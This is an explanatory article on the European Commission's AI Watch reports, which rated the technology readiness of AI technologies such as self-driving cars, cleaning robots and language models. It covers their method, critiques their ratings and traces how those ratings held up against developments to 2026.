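# The European Commission's AI Watch reports on the technology readiness of AI (2020 and 2022)

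## What are the two reports, and what is a technology readiness level?

In 2020 and 2022 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science and knowledge service, published two reports on how close AI technologies were to practical use. The reports rate machine translation, facial recognition, self-driving cars and other technologies by technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale of maturity that runs from basic principles observed (1) to a system proven in actual use (9). The European Union uses the same scale when it funds research. The authors applied it to AI because a celebrated paper or a high score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) often doesn't lead to technology that works outside the laboratory.

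Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo (2020) wrote the first edition, *AI Watch: Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*. The Joint Research Centre's catalogue dates it to 27 November 2020, though the second edition gives December. An Elsevier journal published an academic version, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*, in January 2021. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) revised the ratings and added new technologies in the second edition, *AI Watch: Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, which EconPapers dates to May 2022.

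A panel of specialists commented on the ratings. The authors call it independent, which overstates its distance from them. In 2020, fourteen of its sixteen members worked at either the Commission or the Universitat Politècnica de València, as the authors did. The second edition lists one of them, Carlos Monserrat, as both a panel member and an author.

Both editions are part of AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring AI in Europe. In April 2018 the Commission published a European AI strategy that aimed to strengthen industry and spread the use of AI, prepare for social and economic change, and secure an ethical and legal framework. In December 2018 the Commission and the member states agreed a Coordinated Plan on AI, and AI Watch started work the same month to monitor how they carried it out. The JRC ran the service with DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. AI Watch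 explained on its website that readiness mattered because policymakers need accurate forecasts and timelines to act in time. The ratings are expert judgments based on published literature, and AI Watch did not test AI systems itself.

Neither report is binding. Each opens with a notice that its scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission". A high rating does not mean that a product has been approved, and projects can still receive grants if the technology has a low rating.

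### The scale

NASA developed technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the late 1970s to judge the maturity of space technology. The scale began with seven levels and expanded to nine in the 1990s, according to *Scaling up ideas* (Trucco, van Lopik and Zanobetti, 2025), a Commission study of how EU-funded projects move up the scale. A space mission usually has one buyer and a fixed objective, so an orderly progression from idea to flight describes its development fairly well. *Scaling up ideas* notes that innovation elsewhere tends to proceed by trial and error, with setbacks that the scale doesn't account for.

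The scale spread anyway, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes TRLs in *Appendix VIII* as the most common measure for communicating the readiness of new technologies. The Commission adopted them, with slightly altered wording, for Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that began in 2014. *Technology readiness levels (TRL)*, an annex to the programme's first calls, defines each level in a single line. The table pairs those definitions with the test setting and typical output that the JRC gives for each level.

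| TRL | EU definition | Setting | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Laboratory | Papers on the principles |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated | Laboratory | Papers on possible applications |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Laboratory | Laboratory measurements |
| 4 | Technology validated in lab | Laboratory | Laboratory test results |
| 5 | Technology validated in relevant environment | Near-real | Validated components |
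| 6 | Technology demonstrated in relevant environment | Near-real | Prototype test results |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in operational environment | Real | Prototype results from the real setting |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | Real | Test results for the final configuration |
| 9 | Actual system proven in operational environment | Real | Reports from actual use |

At the laboratory levels (TRL 1 to 4), researchers start with a principle, describe an application on paper, experiment on separate parts, and then roughly assemble the parts to show that they work together. Both editions assign TRL 1 to 3 to the most ambitious kind of virtual assistant, one that can discuss any topic professionally, catch irony and anticipate what its user wants. Fundamental research comes before TRL 1. Some people call it TRL 0, a label the reports mention but do not use.

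Levels 5 and 6 require a relevant environment, meaning conditions close to those of real use or a simulation of them. The authors give the example of Atari video games, on which researchers have tested many learning programs. Testing some components in such a simulated world counts towards TRL 5, and testing a complete autonomous system there counts towards TRL 6.

From TRL 7 onward, the technology has to work in its operational environment, the real setting it is meant for. A prototype being tested in a hospital ward or a vehicle is at TRL 7. At TRL 8, the system is in its final form and its developers have checked it against its specification. At TRL 9, the system is in actual use. Simple customer-service chatbots, such as those that help people buy tickets, had reached TRL 9 by 2020.

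Relevant and operational environments are easy to confuse. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues confuse them when discussing the early history of virtual assistants. They write that programs such as the Unix Consultant, which answered questions about the Unix operating system, never got beyond successful demonstrations in "relevant scenarios", and they rate this as TRL 7. By their own definitions, a demonstration in a relevant environment supports TRL 6 at most.

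The short EU definition of TRL 8 requires a system to be "qualified" but doesn't mention regulators. In the 2020 report, "qualified" means, among other things, that regulators have certified the system for deployment, so it is ready for sale. The checklist at the back of both editions also includes certifications and licences from regulators. A technically finished product that still lacks a legally required approval therefore does not reach TRL 8.

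TRL 9 means that a system is in general use, but the system can still have serious faults. The authors say that developers may keep improving a product for months or years in response to user feedback. They also allow for a TRL to go down, since general use may expose flaws or safety problems that lead the operator to withdraw the system and assessors to reconsider one or more of its levels.

The authors argue that a technology cannot transform society before it reaches TRL 9, the last level, because until then it affects too little of ordinary life. They add that readiness depends on context, so a driverless train may be ready for an underground line but not for the general railway network. This is why they rate each technology several times, at increasing levels of generality.

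### Readers and scope

The reports are for researchers and companies drafting funding proposals, who have to work out which TRL they can reach, and for the evaluators and policymakers who judge how high a proposal would really get. Readers new to TRLs can also use either edition as an introduction.

The authors consider every branch of AI and treat data and computing power, as well as techniques, as part of readiness. They leave out the financial cost of deployment, the labour market, economic benefits, regulatory delay and social acceptance, although they recognise that these factors determine what happens to a product. They write that readiness does not guarantee success, and cite Microsoft's Clippy, an animated office assistant that reached the market and turned people against assistants. They also observe that companies sometimes sell products before they are ready, so being on sale does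 not by itself prove that a product has reached TRL 9.

The smaller of two problems with the exclusions concerns cost. The introduction to each edition names affordable deployment as one of the conditions that limit where AI is ready, but the scope section, about a page later, excludes deployment costs.

Regulatory delay is harder to exclude. If TRL 8 requires a certificate, a finished system waiting for one stays at TRL 7, so the delay affects the rating whether or not the authors intended it to. The exclusion can still hold if a rating records only whether the certificate exists on the day of assessment, not how long it took or when the next one will come. That is good enough for describing the present but much less satisfactory for forecasting, which both editions use their charts to do, because the step from TRL 7 to TRL 8 may depend more on a licensing office than on engineering.

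The certificate requirement also affects some technologies more than others. A self-driving car needs official approval and a film recommender generally does not, so TRL 8 is a higher bar for the car, which matters when comparing the two. The authors would also accept some competitions on Kaggle, an online platform for data-science contests, as evidence for TRL 8, even though no regulator is involved, because the contests use real cases and the resulting models could go straight into use. The difference between technologies has probably changed since 2022, because the EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, places requirements on high-risk AI systems. The Joint Research Centre's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) describes current work on the technical standards that providers will need to meet those requirements.

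Other organisations have built separate scales for what TRLs omit. Trucco and colleagues describe two of them. The US Department of Energy's Adoption Readiness Level covers factors such as market acceptance and licensing requirements. The other is a Social Readiness Level, which the Commission trialled in its 2025 calls on climate, energy and mobility.

### The warning about funding calls

Many EU calls since Horizon 2020 have asked for a particular TRL. The JRC authors accept this when the call is for a product that can go on sale when the project ends, but in both editions they worry about its effect on research. A team that has promised a high TRL can simplify its problem, pick one domain where its techniques happen to work, add some ad hoc fixes and hold its demonstration there. The team has then honestly met its target, but the method may still fail in the next domain, and its wider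 effect may be very small. The authors say some calls even encourage this by inviting applicants to illustrate their technology in a single domain of their choice. They consider the problem especially important for Future and Emerging Technologies, a Horizon 2020 scheme for exploratory research.

The authors do not conclude that funders should demand generality instead. Some narrow solutions do extend to other domains, and the authors ask that a proposal state any expectation of this so that evaluators can judge it. A project that aims for too much generality may end up pursuing a vague notion of "artificial general intelligence" that nobody can properly evaluate.

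This argument rests on incentives, and the authors name no funded project that narrowed its problem to meet a target. Trucco and colleagues have since published figures that bear on part of it. For 466 projects in Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, they compared the final TRL named in the call with the one the project had reached or expected to reach. The two matched for 198 projects (42.5%). Another 187 (40.1%) were one level short, 59 were further short, and 22 were higher. Projects are not obliged to reach the level in the call. Since more than half could report a shortfall, the pressure during a project looks milder than the warning implies. The pressure on applicants to promise a high TRL may be stronger. The figures don't show how broad a problem each project took on, which was the authors' main concern.

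### Current use

TRLs remain part of EU funding. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) repeats the nine definitions of 2014 almost word for word and applies them wherever a call requires a TRL. The Commission also uses the scale to monitor the programme as a whole. The study by Trucco and colleagues has usable data on 2,462 projects, 16% of the programme's total. By the projects' own reports, 63% started at TRL 3 or lower, and 47% had finished or expected to finish between TRL 6 and 8. Most of the final levels are expectations, because only 525 of the projects had closed. In October 2025 the Commission presented *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) in Horizon Europe* (2025) to the Council's research working party, which was then negotiating the programme for 2028 to 2034.

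AI Watch ran from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch* page, which lists the Scientific AI Hub as its successor. The Joint Research Centre, which launched the hub in 2025, says the hub's tasks are to gather the centre's research on AI and evaluate AI models for use in science. There appears to be no third edition of the readiness ratings. The 2022 edition is still available on the Commission's knowledge portal, but the AI Watch page lists three other reports, on public services, national strategies and investment, as the project's key outcomes.

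There is little evidence that public bodies have used the ratings. The clearest documented case is the study by Trucco and colleagues, who cite the 2020 edition on the limits of the TRL scale but don't use the report's individual ratings. They write that AI may not fit the scale neatly because an AI system can combine several groups of functions, each of which solves one part of a larger task and may mature independently. For the 2022 edition, the citation tracker Altmetric lists one policy source, the Publications Office of the European Union, which published the report.

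## How did the authors adapt the scale to AI?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept the standard scale of nine readiness levels and added a second dimension, generality, which is the range of tasks and conditions that a technology must handle. Other disciplines have instead changed the number of levels or written extra criteria for each one.

The authors argue that "machine translation is at TRL 7" is meaningless unless its scope is specified. Programs that translate weather bulletins and programs that translate novels are both machine translation, but they may have very different TRLs. The authors therefore plot each technology's ratings on a readiness-vs-generality chart, with the TRL on the vertical axis and generality on the horizontal.

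### Building a chart

The authors first divided AI into seven categories, based on a definition AI Watch uses for its monitoring. They then picked example technologies for each category, relying on their own knowledge of the field and sometimes on the amount of research activity. Virtual assistants combine several categories, so the authors treated them separately.

| Category | Rated in 2020 | Added in 2022 |
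|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Expert systems | |
| Learning | Recommender systems; apprentices by demonstration (systems that learn by watching a person) | Audio-visual content generation |
| Communication | Machine translation; speech recognition | Massive multi-modal models (large language models and their extensions) |
| Perception | Facial recognition; text recognition | |
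| Planning | Transport scheduling systems | |
| Physical interaction | Self-driving cars; home cleaning robots | Logistic robots; inspection and maintenance robots |
| Social and collaborative intelligence | Negotiation agents | |
| Several categories combined | Virtual assistants | |

The authors call the selection representative but not exhaustive. They use "technology" loosely, for methods, application areas and single products. The ratings are best read as sixteen separate cases, because an average would mostly reflect which examples the authors chose.

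Each technology then needed its own generality levels, because no standard scale exists. Expert systems have three levels, recommender systems four and self-driving cars six. The authors looked for milestones in the history of each technology, such as recognising speech from a small vocabulary. A level usually combines the number of tasks a system covers with how well it works in varied conditions, such as background noise. For machine translation and self-driving cars, the authors reused existing scales.

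Each level is supposed to contain all the levels below it. The authors considered treating every product as a separate niche and counting how many niches had reached a high TRL. They rejected this because a field could then score well just by having many very specific solutions.

The reports' main finding is that narrow technologies reach high TRLs and general ones do not. The direction of this finding follows from nesting the levels. A system that can do everything at level 3 can also do everything at level 2, so the best TRL at level 2 can't be lower than the best at level 3. The curve can therefore only fall or stay flat from left to right, and we need evidence only to learn where it drops and how far.

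A system at a higher level can't always do everything that a system at a lower level can. For cars, the authors use the six standard SAE levels of driving automation, which depend largely on how much the human driver still has to do. A driverless shuttle on a fixed route is at level 4, but it can't drive on a motorway as a level 3 car can. The authors point out that the same parking system might be at level 4 by day and level 3 at night, and they describe the levels as a simplification.

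### The best-player rule

At each generality level, the authors record the highest TRL that any research team or company has reached. They prefer this to an average because AI is digital and competitors copy it quickly. Researchers post their papers and code openly, and key people move between universities and large technology companies, taking the technology with them.

This argument works well for translation software but is weaker for robots, which have to be manufactured and maintained. Four of the sixteen technologies are in the physical interaction category. The rule also means that a rating describes the leading system in a field, which may be well ahead of anything an ordinary buyer can get.

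The second edition doesn't apply the rule consistently. For self-driving cars, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give an "average TRL 7" at SAE level 3 and the most common TRL at level 4. They also still write that they identified the best player "as per 2020". That date, like a later reference to "the twelve AI technologies we have analysed", is probably left over from the first edition, since the chapter on cars cites events from July 2021. The date may be correct for home cleaning robots, because the latest dated source in that chapter is from 2020.

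### The rubric, the panel and the error bars

The authors assign TRLs with a checklist that they adapted from a US Air Force Research Laboratory tool and included at the back of each edition. It gives each level a question, a short description and a list of characteristics. At TRL 3, for instance, researchers have established metrics and run experiments on small representative data sets. At TRL 4, they have moved on to full-scale problems and shown, with some ad hoc integration, that the modules work together. At TRL 7, a prototype has passed field tests, and engineers have tested each interface under stressed and abnormal conditions.

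The rubric fits AI awkwardly. It mentions flight testing, and at TRL 8 it requires software to be "thoroughly debugged", which is hard to apply to a neural network whose errors come from what it has learned rather than from faulty code. No item sets a minimum accuracy or covers whether a system still works when real-world data change. The rubric also doesn't specify how many characteristics a technology must have to reach a level.

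A more serious problem is that the lists for TRL 6, 7 and 8 all include simulated operational environments, although the main text reserves TRL 7 and above for the real setting. Two assessors could cite the same simulation and give different ratings.

The authors made a first assessment themselves and then asked the panel to apply the rubric to particular technologies, suggest relevant research and point out problems. Where doubt remained, they drew a vertical error bar on the chart. A bar may reflect missing information, a vague definition, the authors' limited expertise in a subfield or a minor disagreement among the experts.

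Some bars also reflect differences between products. For expert systems that update their own knowledge, the bar runs from TRL 5 to TRL 9, partly because some systems were prototypes and others were commercial products, even though only the most advanced system should count under the best-player rule. The bars are useful as warnings, but they aren't confidence intervals, and two bars of the same length may reflect quite different uncertainties.

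The 2022 panel was the same as the 2020 panel, except that it no longer included Filipe Jones Mourao of the Commission, whose listed field was AI and robotics, although the second edition added two kinds of robot. The panel had fifteen members for sixteen technologies, so some ratings may have relied on only one or two specialists. The authors accept that a larger group with more training would give more robust ratings. They suggest the Delphi method, in which experts answer independently, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This would also give a systematic way to calculate the error bars.

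### An example: home cleaning robots

The 2022 chart for home cleaning robots has three generality levels.

| Generality level | What the robot must do | Evidence | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specialised cleaning | One task, such as vacuuming or window cleaning, without handling varied objects | Many products on sale | 9 |
| 2. Specialised tasks with objects | One task that involves handling varied household objects, such as folding laundry or ironing | Research prototypes | 3 |
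| 3. General cleaning | Many household chores with the same robot | None beyond very early research | 1 |

Robot vacuum cleaners show why the authors wanted the second dimension. A technology can be stuck at TRL 7 until somebody narrows its scope, and a robot that only has to vacuum floors along simple paths reached TRL 9. The authors don't think this robot transformed society, but they expect that one able to do the whole cleaning job would, because it would affect millions of jobs and the way people organise their homes. In 2022 they saw little progress towards such a robot. Manufacturers were competing by adding video calls and voice assistants rather than the ability to handle objects.

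The TRL of 3 at the second level is open to question. The authors say they took the best case among several tasks, and they cite prototypes that folded laundry and ironed clothes, though making a bed was still slightly beyond a working prototype. A robot that folds laundry presumably has cameras, arms and software that work together, which is characteristic of TRL 4, so a rating of 4 seems at least as defensible.

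Also, only level 3 includes the abilities of the levels below it. Levels 1 and 2 are both collections of single-purpose machines, so a robot that folds laundry can't vacuum the floor.

### Reading steep and flat curves

The curve for home cleaning robots falls from TRL 9 to 3 to 1, which the authors consider steep. They take a steep drop as a sign that the next level needs fundamental research, and probably new techniques. They think a flat curve at middling TRLs suggests that the basic ideas already exist and that the remaining obstacles may be safety, usability or public expectations. They generally see flat curves as more promising.

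They add that if no level of a technology has reached TRL 9, there is usually no industry selling it and paying for further research, so a flat curve may not rise quickly. Self-driving cars were an exception because wealthy carmakers existed long before the technology did.

Both axes are ordinal, meaning they put levels in order without measuring the distance between them. Nobody can say whether going from TRL 3 to TRL 4 takes as much work as going from TRL 8 to TRL 9, or how much more general level 3 is than level 2. The slope of a line on such a chart therefore has no fixed meaning. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that a grid would be more accurate than a line chart and that the lines between the points may have no meaning.

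The shape of the curve also depends on where the authors draw the levels of generality. If they had added a level for robots that handle only one familiar type of object and rated it TRL 6, the drop from 9 to 3 would have become two drops of three. The curve would have looked much gentler, even though the robots were the same.

The authors admit that splitting a level can flatten a curve, but they see a benefit in it. A step that looks impossible may become manageable once researchers break it into smaller ones, and robot vacuum cleaners were one such intermediate step. Splitting levels is sensible for planning research, but it makes slopes less reliable for forecasting, since two teams could divide the same technology differently and disagree about how promising it is.

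Comparisons that rely only on order don't have this problem. One can still meaningfully say that vacuuming had reached TRL 9 and ironing had not, or that the same level of a technology had a higher TRL in 2020 than in 2010. The authors chart virtual assistants at several dates and consider this historical view a firmer basis for extrapolation than a single chart.

### The proposal to use benchmarks

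The authors wanted to base future ratings on numbers as well as expert opinion. They considered patents and sales but thought these measures focused too much on the past. They preferred benchmarks, because the conditions of a test sometimes correspond to a particular TRL. For example, some benchmarks for self-driving cars would qualify as the operational testing platforms that the scale associates with TRL 7. The authors proposed to map benchmarks onto TRLs with the AIcollaboratory, a platform they had helped create for collecting and comparing evaluations of AI systems.

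They left the work for later, partly because of its size and partly because they saw several problems:

- Most benchmarks produce a score and not a pass or fail, so somebody has to decide what score is good enough for a given TRL. Some tasks have several measures, which can conflict.
- An overall score can hide where a system fails. A face recognition system might score 70% and make most of its errors on noisy pictures, in which case it has only mastered a narrower version of the task. The authors suggest much higher thresholds, such as 99%.
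- Developers can tune a system to the benchmark instead of the real problem, so that a technology rated TRL 7 never gets to TRL 9.

It is unclear whether anyone has completed this mapping. Two of the authors, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, have since worked on the second problem with a different kind of scale in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Its 18 rubrics rate how much a test question requires various abilities and types of knowledge, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A classic test of whether someone understands another person's false belief might score 4 for social understanding and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

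They had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, then used the results of 15 language models to work out each model's level on every scale. If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. A single average can't explain failures this way. These predictions were also better than the baseline methods' predictions on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

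This deals with much of the face recognition problem, but it measures ability rather than readiness. A model could reach a high level on all 18 scales before anyone tried it in a hospital or an office. Zhou and colleagues consider better benchmark evaluation a prerequisite for assessing AI in the real world.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has taken a similar approach. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine indicators, which include language, creativity, vision and the manipulation of objects. Each indicator has five levels, ordered by difficulty. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 requires AI to match every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD credits Hernández-Orallo and other experts with developing the indicators.

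For each indicator, the OECD gives the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Like the JRC authors, it rates the state of the art rather than a typical system. It uses benchmark results where they exist and expert judgment where they don't, and 25 outside researchers reviewed the indicators in late 2024. The ratings date from November 2024, and the OECD planned a first update for early 2026. The OECD's five levels are much like the generality levels on the horizontal axis of a readiness-vs-generality chart, but it has no readiness axis to show whether anyone has a finished product.

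### Scales for individual projects

The JRC charts show the progress of the best team in the world. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a scale for companies to judge whether their own systems are ready for the next stage. The scale runs from 0 to 9, and a project has to pass a review before it moves up. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team. Product managers typically become involved around level 4, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the system.

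A document called a TRL Card accompanies the project through these reviews. One example card, for software that examines images of brain tissue, lists an accuracy above 0.97 on five main types of brain cancer but includes a warning that changing the imaging source would require retraining the whole model. Projects can also move back down, and must return to level 7 or lower if a team changes any component of a deployed system. A system's overall level is that of its least mature part, a much stricter standard than the best-player rule.

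Lavin and colleagues also supply requirements that the JRC rubric lacks, such as monitoring a deployed system for changes in its data. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) likewise criticise the JRC scale for having no AI-specific criteria for moving up a level. They combined it with the scale of Lavin and colleagues and a third framework into a single nine-level scale. Their version makes generality a rule by giving a project the level that its evidence supports for the scope it claims. Known weaknesses then limit the rating. For example, if a project's team admits that it may not have the legal right to use its data, the project can't go above level 4, however good its experiments are.

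Vasquez and colleagues also had a language model rate ten graduate theses from written summaries. The average was 4.7 with the original TRLs and 6.2 with the JRC version, which put six of the theses at TRL 7. One of the model's TRL 7 ratings was for a method that its author had tested with a real camera on a single object. The model's output described the test as too narrow to show broader generality, but the rating wasn't lowered. The sample is small and there were no expert ratings to compare with, so the result doesn't show that the JRC scale inflates ratings when people use it. It does suggest that telling an assessor to consider generality may not be enough, and that the scale depends heavily on the separate ratings for each level of generality, which the model didn't have to produce.

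## How were language models rated in 2022, and how have the ratings held up?

The second edition added an entry on massive multi-modal models, its name for large language models and their extensions to images, sound and other data. The authors considered three OpenAI systems. GPT-3 (2020) writes text, DALL-E (2021) draws pictures from written descriptions, and CLIP (2021) matches pictures with text. The report came out in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

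Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also added an entry on audio-visual content generation. The two overlap, since both use DALL-E and CLIP as evidence.

| Technology | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive multi-modal models | Language tasks: "high" TRLs | Tasks beyond language, such as images and sound: TRL 3–5 | Reasoning and common sense: TRL 1–3 |
| Audio-visual content generation | Simple image editing: TRL 9 | Moving or synchronised content, such as deepfakes: about TRL 5–9 | Open-ended creation: TRL 1–5 in the caption, 2–6 in the text |

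The report's summary table lists the first entry as "Natural Language Generation", a name that fits only level 1. The introduction to the communication chapter mentions only two technologies, translation and speech recognition, so the entry was probably added late or widened during drafting.

### The reasons for the ratings

A language model learns from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow others. GPT-3 and similar models use a design called the Transformer. Its attention mechanism lets the model relate a word to any other word in the passage, however far apart they are, whereas earlier designs depended on the words' positions. The 2022 AI Watch report attributes the rapid progress to scale (more data and better hardware) and to transfer learning, which means reusing what a model learned on one task for another.

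Level 1 got a high rating in 2022 because the models could take on a new task after seeing very few examples, which impressed the authors more than the fluency of the text. GPT-3 could answer questions, summarise long documents, translate and write computer code without specific training for most of these tasks. The leading multilingual models each covered around 100 languages, but the authors' main doubt was how well they handled unusual varieties or languages with little written text.

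At level 2, researchers had applied similar models to speech, tables, proteins and molecules, but most of the work was on ordinary colour images and a few traditional vision tasks. Level 3 covers physics, causality, time and what other people are thinking. The 2022 report identified two obstacles at this level. Language models predict only the next low-level step, while people facing a hard problem first make a high-level plan. There were also few examples of high-level reasoning for the models to learn from.

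The method requires each level to include the one below it, but level 3 doesn't include level 2, because a text-only model can reason about causes without processing pictures.

Audio-visual generation was rated TRL 9 at level 1 because photo editors and filters that sharpen or colour pictures were already on sale. At level 2, software that matched lip movements to speech was at the prototype stage (TRL 5 to 7), while tools that removed objects from a picture or made one person imitate another's movements were on the market or close to it (TRL 7 to 9). The caption for level 2 gives TRL 9 but also describes the work as "prototype developments".

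The entry presents two key techniques, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces pictures, a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and the first improves by learning from its failures. These networks produced pictures 32 pixels wide in 2014 and convincing faces 1,024 pixels wide in 2019. A variational autoencoder compresses pictures into short numerical descriptions and learns to rebuild the pictures from them. New descriptions then produce new pictures, though these are often blurry.

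### What the two editions forecast

The closing chapters of the two editions are nearly identical. The authors admit that "we are still terribly bad at predicting" which capabilities and products will arrive, even in the short term. Most of their forecasts have no date, which makes them hard to score.

The reports judge how promising a technology is partly by the shape of its chart. The second edition puts massive multi-modal models, audio-visual generation and self-driving cars among the flatter, more promising curves, and home cleaning robots and learning by demonstration among the steep ones. In the first edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also named speech, facial and text recognition and self-driving cars as possible sources of massive change in the short or medium term, although they had listed text recognition among the steep curves a few pages earlier. The second edition keeps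 the general point but drops these examples.

Both editions predict that people will adopt AI quickly. Electricity took 70 years to reach mass adoption and the internet took 20. According to both editions, voice technology was already spreading faster, although ageing populations might slow it down. They also note that a large company can turn an early technique into a product in under a year, as Google did when it added the language model BERT to its search engine.

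The authors' main attempt to extrapolate from more than one date is their history of virtual assistants, which charts the technology in 2000, 2010 and 2020. The ratings below are for level 2, assistants that can answer spoken questions on many subjects.

| Period | Milestones | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Speech recognition on personal computers; IBM's Simon (1994), a phone with email and a calendar but only menus to control them | 1–3 |
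| 2000s | Google Voice Search (2002); the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha (2009); prototypes of IBM's Watson, which succeeded on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 | 3–7 |
| 2010s | Siri (2011), Google Now (2012), Microsoft's Cortana (2013), Amazon Echo (2014) | 7–9 |

In 2000 the steep drop in readiness came just before level 2, and by 2020 it came just after. The authors inferred that the readiness of level 3, an assistant that can discuss anything and anticipate its user's needs, might soon rise too, because companies were investing heavily and level 2 assistants were widely used. They expected a major transformation if assistants could handle a very wide range of tasks.

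This was a good forecast, but the authors didn't foresee where the advance would come from. The second edition reprints the history without adding a curve for 2022 and doesn't connect it to the new entry on language models. It still rates level 3 assistants at TRL 1 to 3. The authors also assumed that assistants would leave complex reasoning to expert systems and planning software, and might later incorporate these as separate services.

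Elsewhere in the second edition, the authors make some more specific predictions:

- They did not expect a near-term breakthrough to TRL 9 in learning tasks in any domain from a few examples. Researchers had worked on the problem for decades, and the authors thought it might depend on symbolic representations of knowledge.
- They called high-quality automatic translation of any text a "utopia" in the short or mid-term. Literary texts were the obvious difficulty, because software could not interpret context or fully handle metaphor and humour.
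- They thought larger models and datasets would solve noise and accents in speech recognition in the short or medium term, but that emotion and the speaker's intentions would take much longer.
- They expected drones that inspect structures and do simple maintenance to go from TRL 7 to TRL 9 in three to five years, a window that runs to 2027.

### Ratings that were wrong when published

Some ratings conflicted with evidence that already existed, in two cases in the same report.

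The clearest error concerns driverless taxis. The 2022 report rates SAE level 4 at TRL 4 to 7 and states that there are no commercial systems at that level anywhere in the world, because no legal framework supports them. The next page describes the driverless taxis that Waymo had been running in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020, which were open to the general public. The fleet was small and the area was easy to drive in, but the report had just accepted TRL 9 for level 3 traffic-jam systems despite their limited scale. By the best-player rule, Waymo's service should have put level 4 at TRL 9 too. Waymo has since opened to the public in other American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles.

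Systems that learn by demonstration also got too low a rating at the level where they must pick up tasks in any domain from a few examples. The authors gave this level TRL 2 because they found no evidence beyond a formulated concept. Yet they praise this ability in their entry on language models and cite the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 was not reliable, and it did not learn from videos or recordings of someone at work, which the level also covers. But experiments had shown that it could pick up many different text tasks from a handful of examples, which is at least a proof of concept (TRL 3).

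High-quality translation within a restricted domain received a rating of TRL 1 to 3, and the research that the authors cite as recent dates from 2006. Canada's METEO system had been in daily use since the late 1970s, translating weather bulletins, a very restricted domain, from English to French with little correction by people.

All three ratings were too low. The 2022 AI Watch report seems to have judged each entry largely on the literature of its own field, so the ratings didn't reflect evidence from a neighbouring field.

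### Ratings that later products overtook

Other ratings were reasonable in early 2022 but soon out of date. The rating for open-ended image generation dated fastest. DALL-E was a research system when the authors rated it, and in September 2022 OpenAI opened its successor, DALL-E 2, to everyone. Image generation is now plainly at TRL 9. ChatGPT's users make 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview-based article in the newsletter Big Technology.

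Most of the new image generators used neither of the two techniques in the 2022 entry. They used diffusion, in which a model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. AI Watch had taken flat curves as a sign that the basic ideas already existed. The curve did rise quickly, but much of the rise came from diffusion rather than the techniques in the entry.

Video took longer, but in 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generates short clips with matching speech and sound from a written description. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for a newsletter. From that single request it produced a video with a twist ending, and Mollick saw creativity and judgment in it.

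Assistants changed even more. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI announced these figures at a press briefing covered by Bloomberg. About 250 million people a week use the voice mode, including for dictation, and ClawBeat attributes the voice mode's success to models that can be interrupted and that make small listening noises while the user talks.

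Open-ended conversation, the core of the level 3 assistant, has therefore gone from TRL 1–3 to TRL 9 in about four years. Level 3 also requires an assistant to learn its user's routines and act before being asked. User numbers alone don't show that people rely on assistants for this, so a single rating for the whole level would hide an important difference in readiness between conversation and these other abilities.

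The two upper levels of the language model entry have also moved. Models that accept pictures and speech are now ordinary products. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. Such models still generate text one small piece at a time, as the report described, but it overestimated how much this would limit them. They can write out a plan and then follow it.

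Coding agents, for example, have no separate entry in the 2022 report, which mentions computer code as one of the things GPT-3 could write. Since 2025, products such as Anthropic's Claude Code have taken an instruction in ordinary language, edited the files of an existing program, run it and corrected their own mistakes. These products are evidence against the forecast about learning in any domain. The authors expected a system that could learn any routine task from a few examples to transform programmers' work. Language models began to transform it without the symbolic methods that the authors thought might be necessary.

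Translation is harder to score. Language models can translate both novels and manuals, and in November 2025 Amazon launched Kindle Translate, a service for self-published e-books. Automatic translation of unrestricted text is therefore in commercial use. But the forecast concerned *high-quality* translation, and the authors never set a standard for it, so a publisher of detective stories and a translator of poetry could reasonably disagree about whether current systems provide it.

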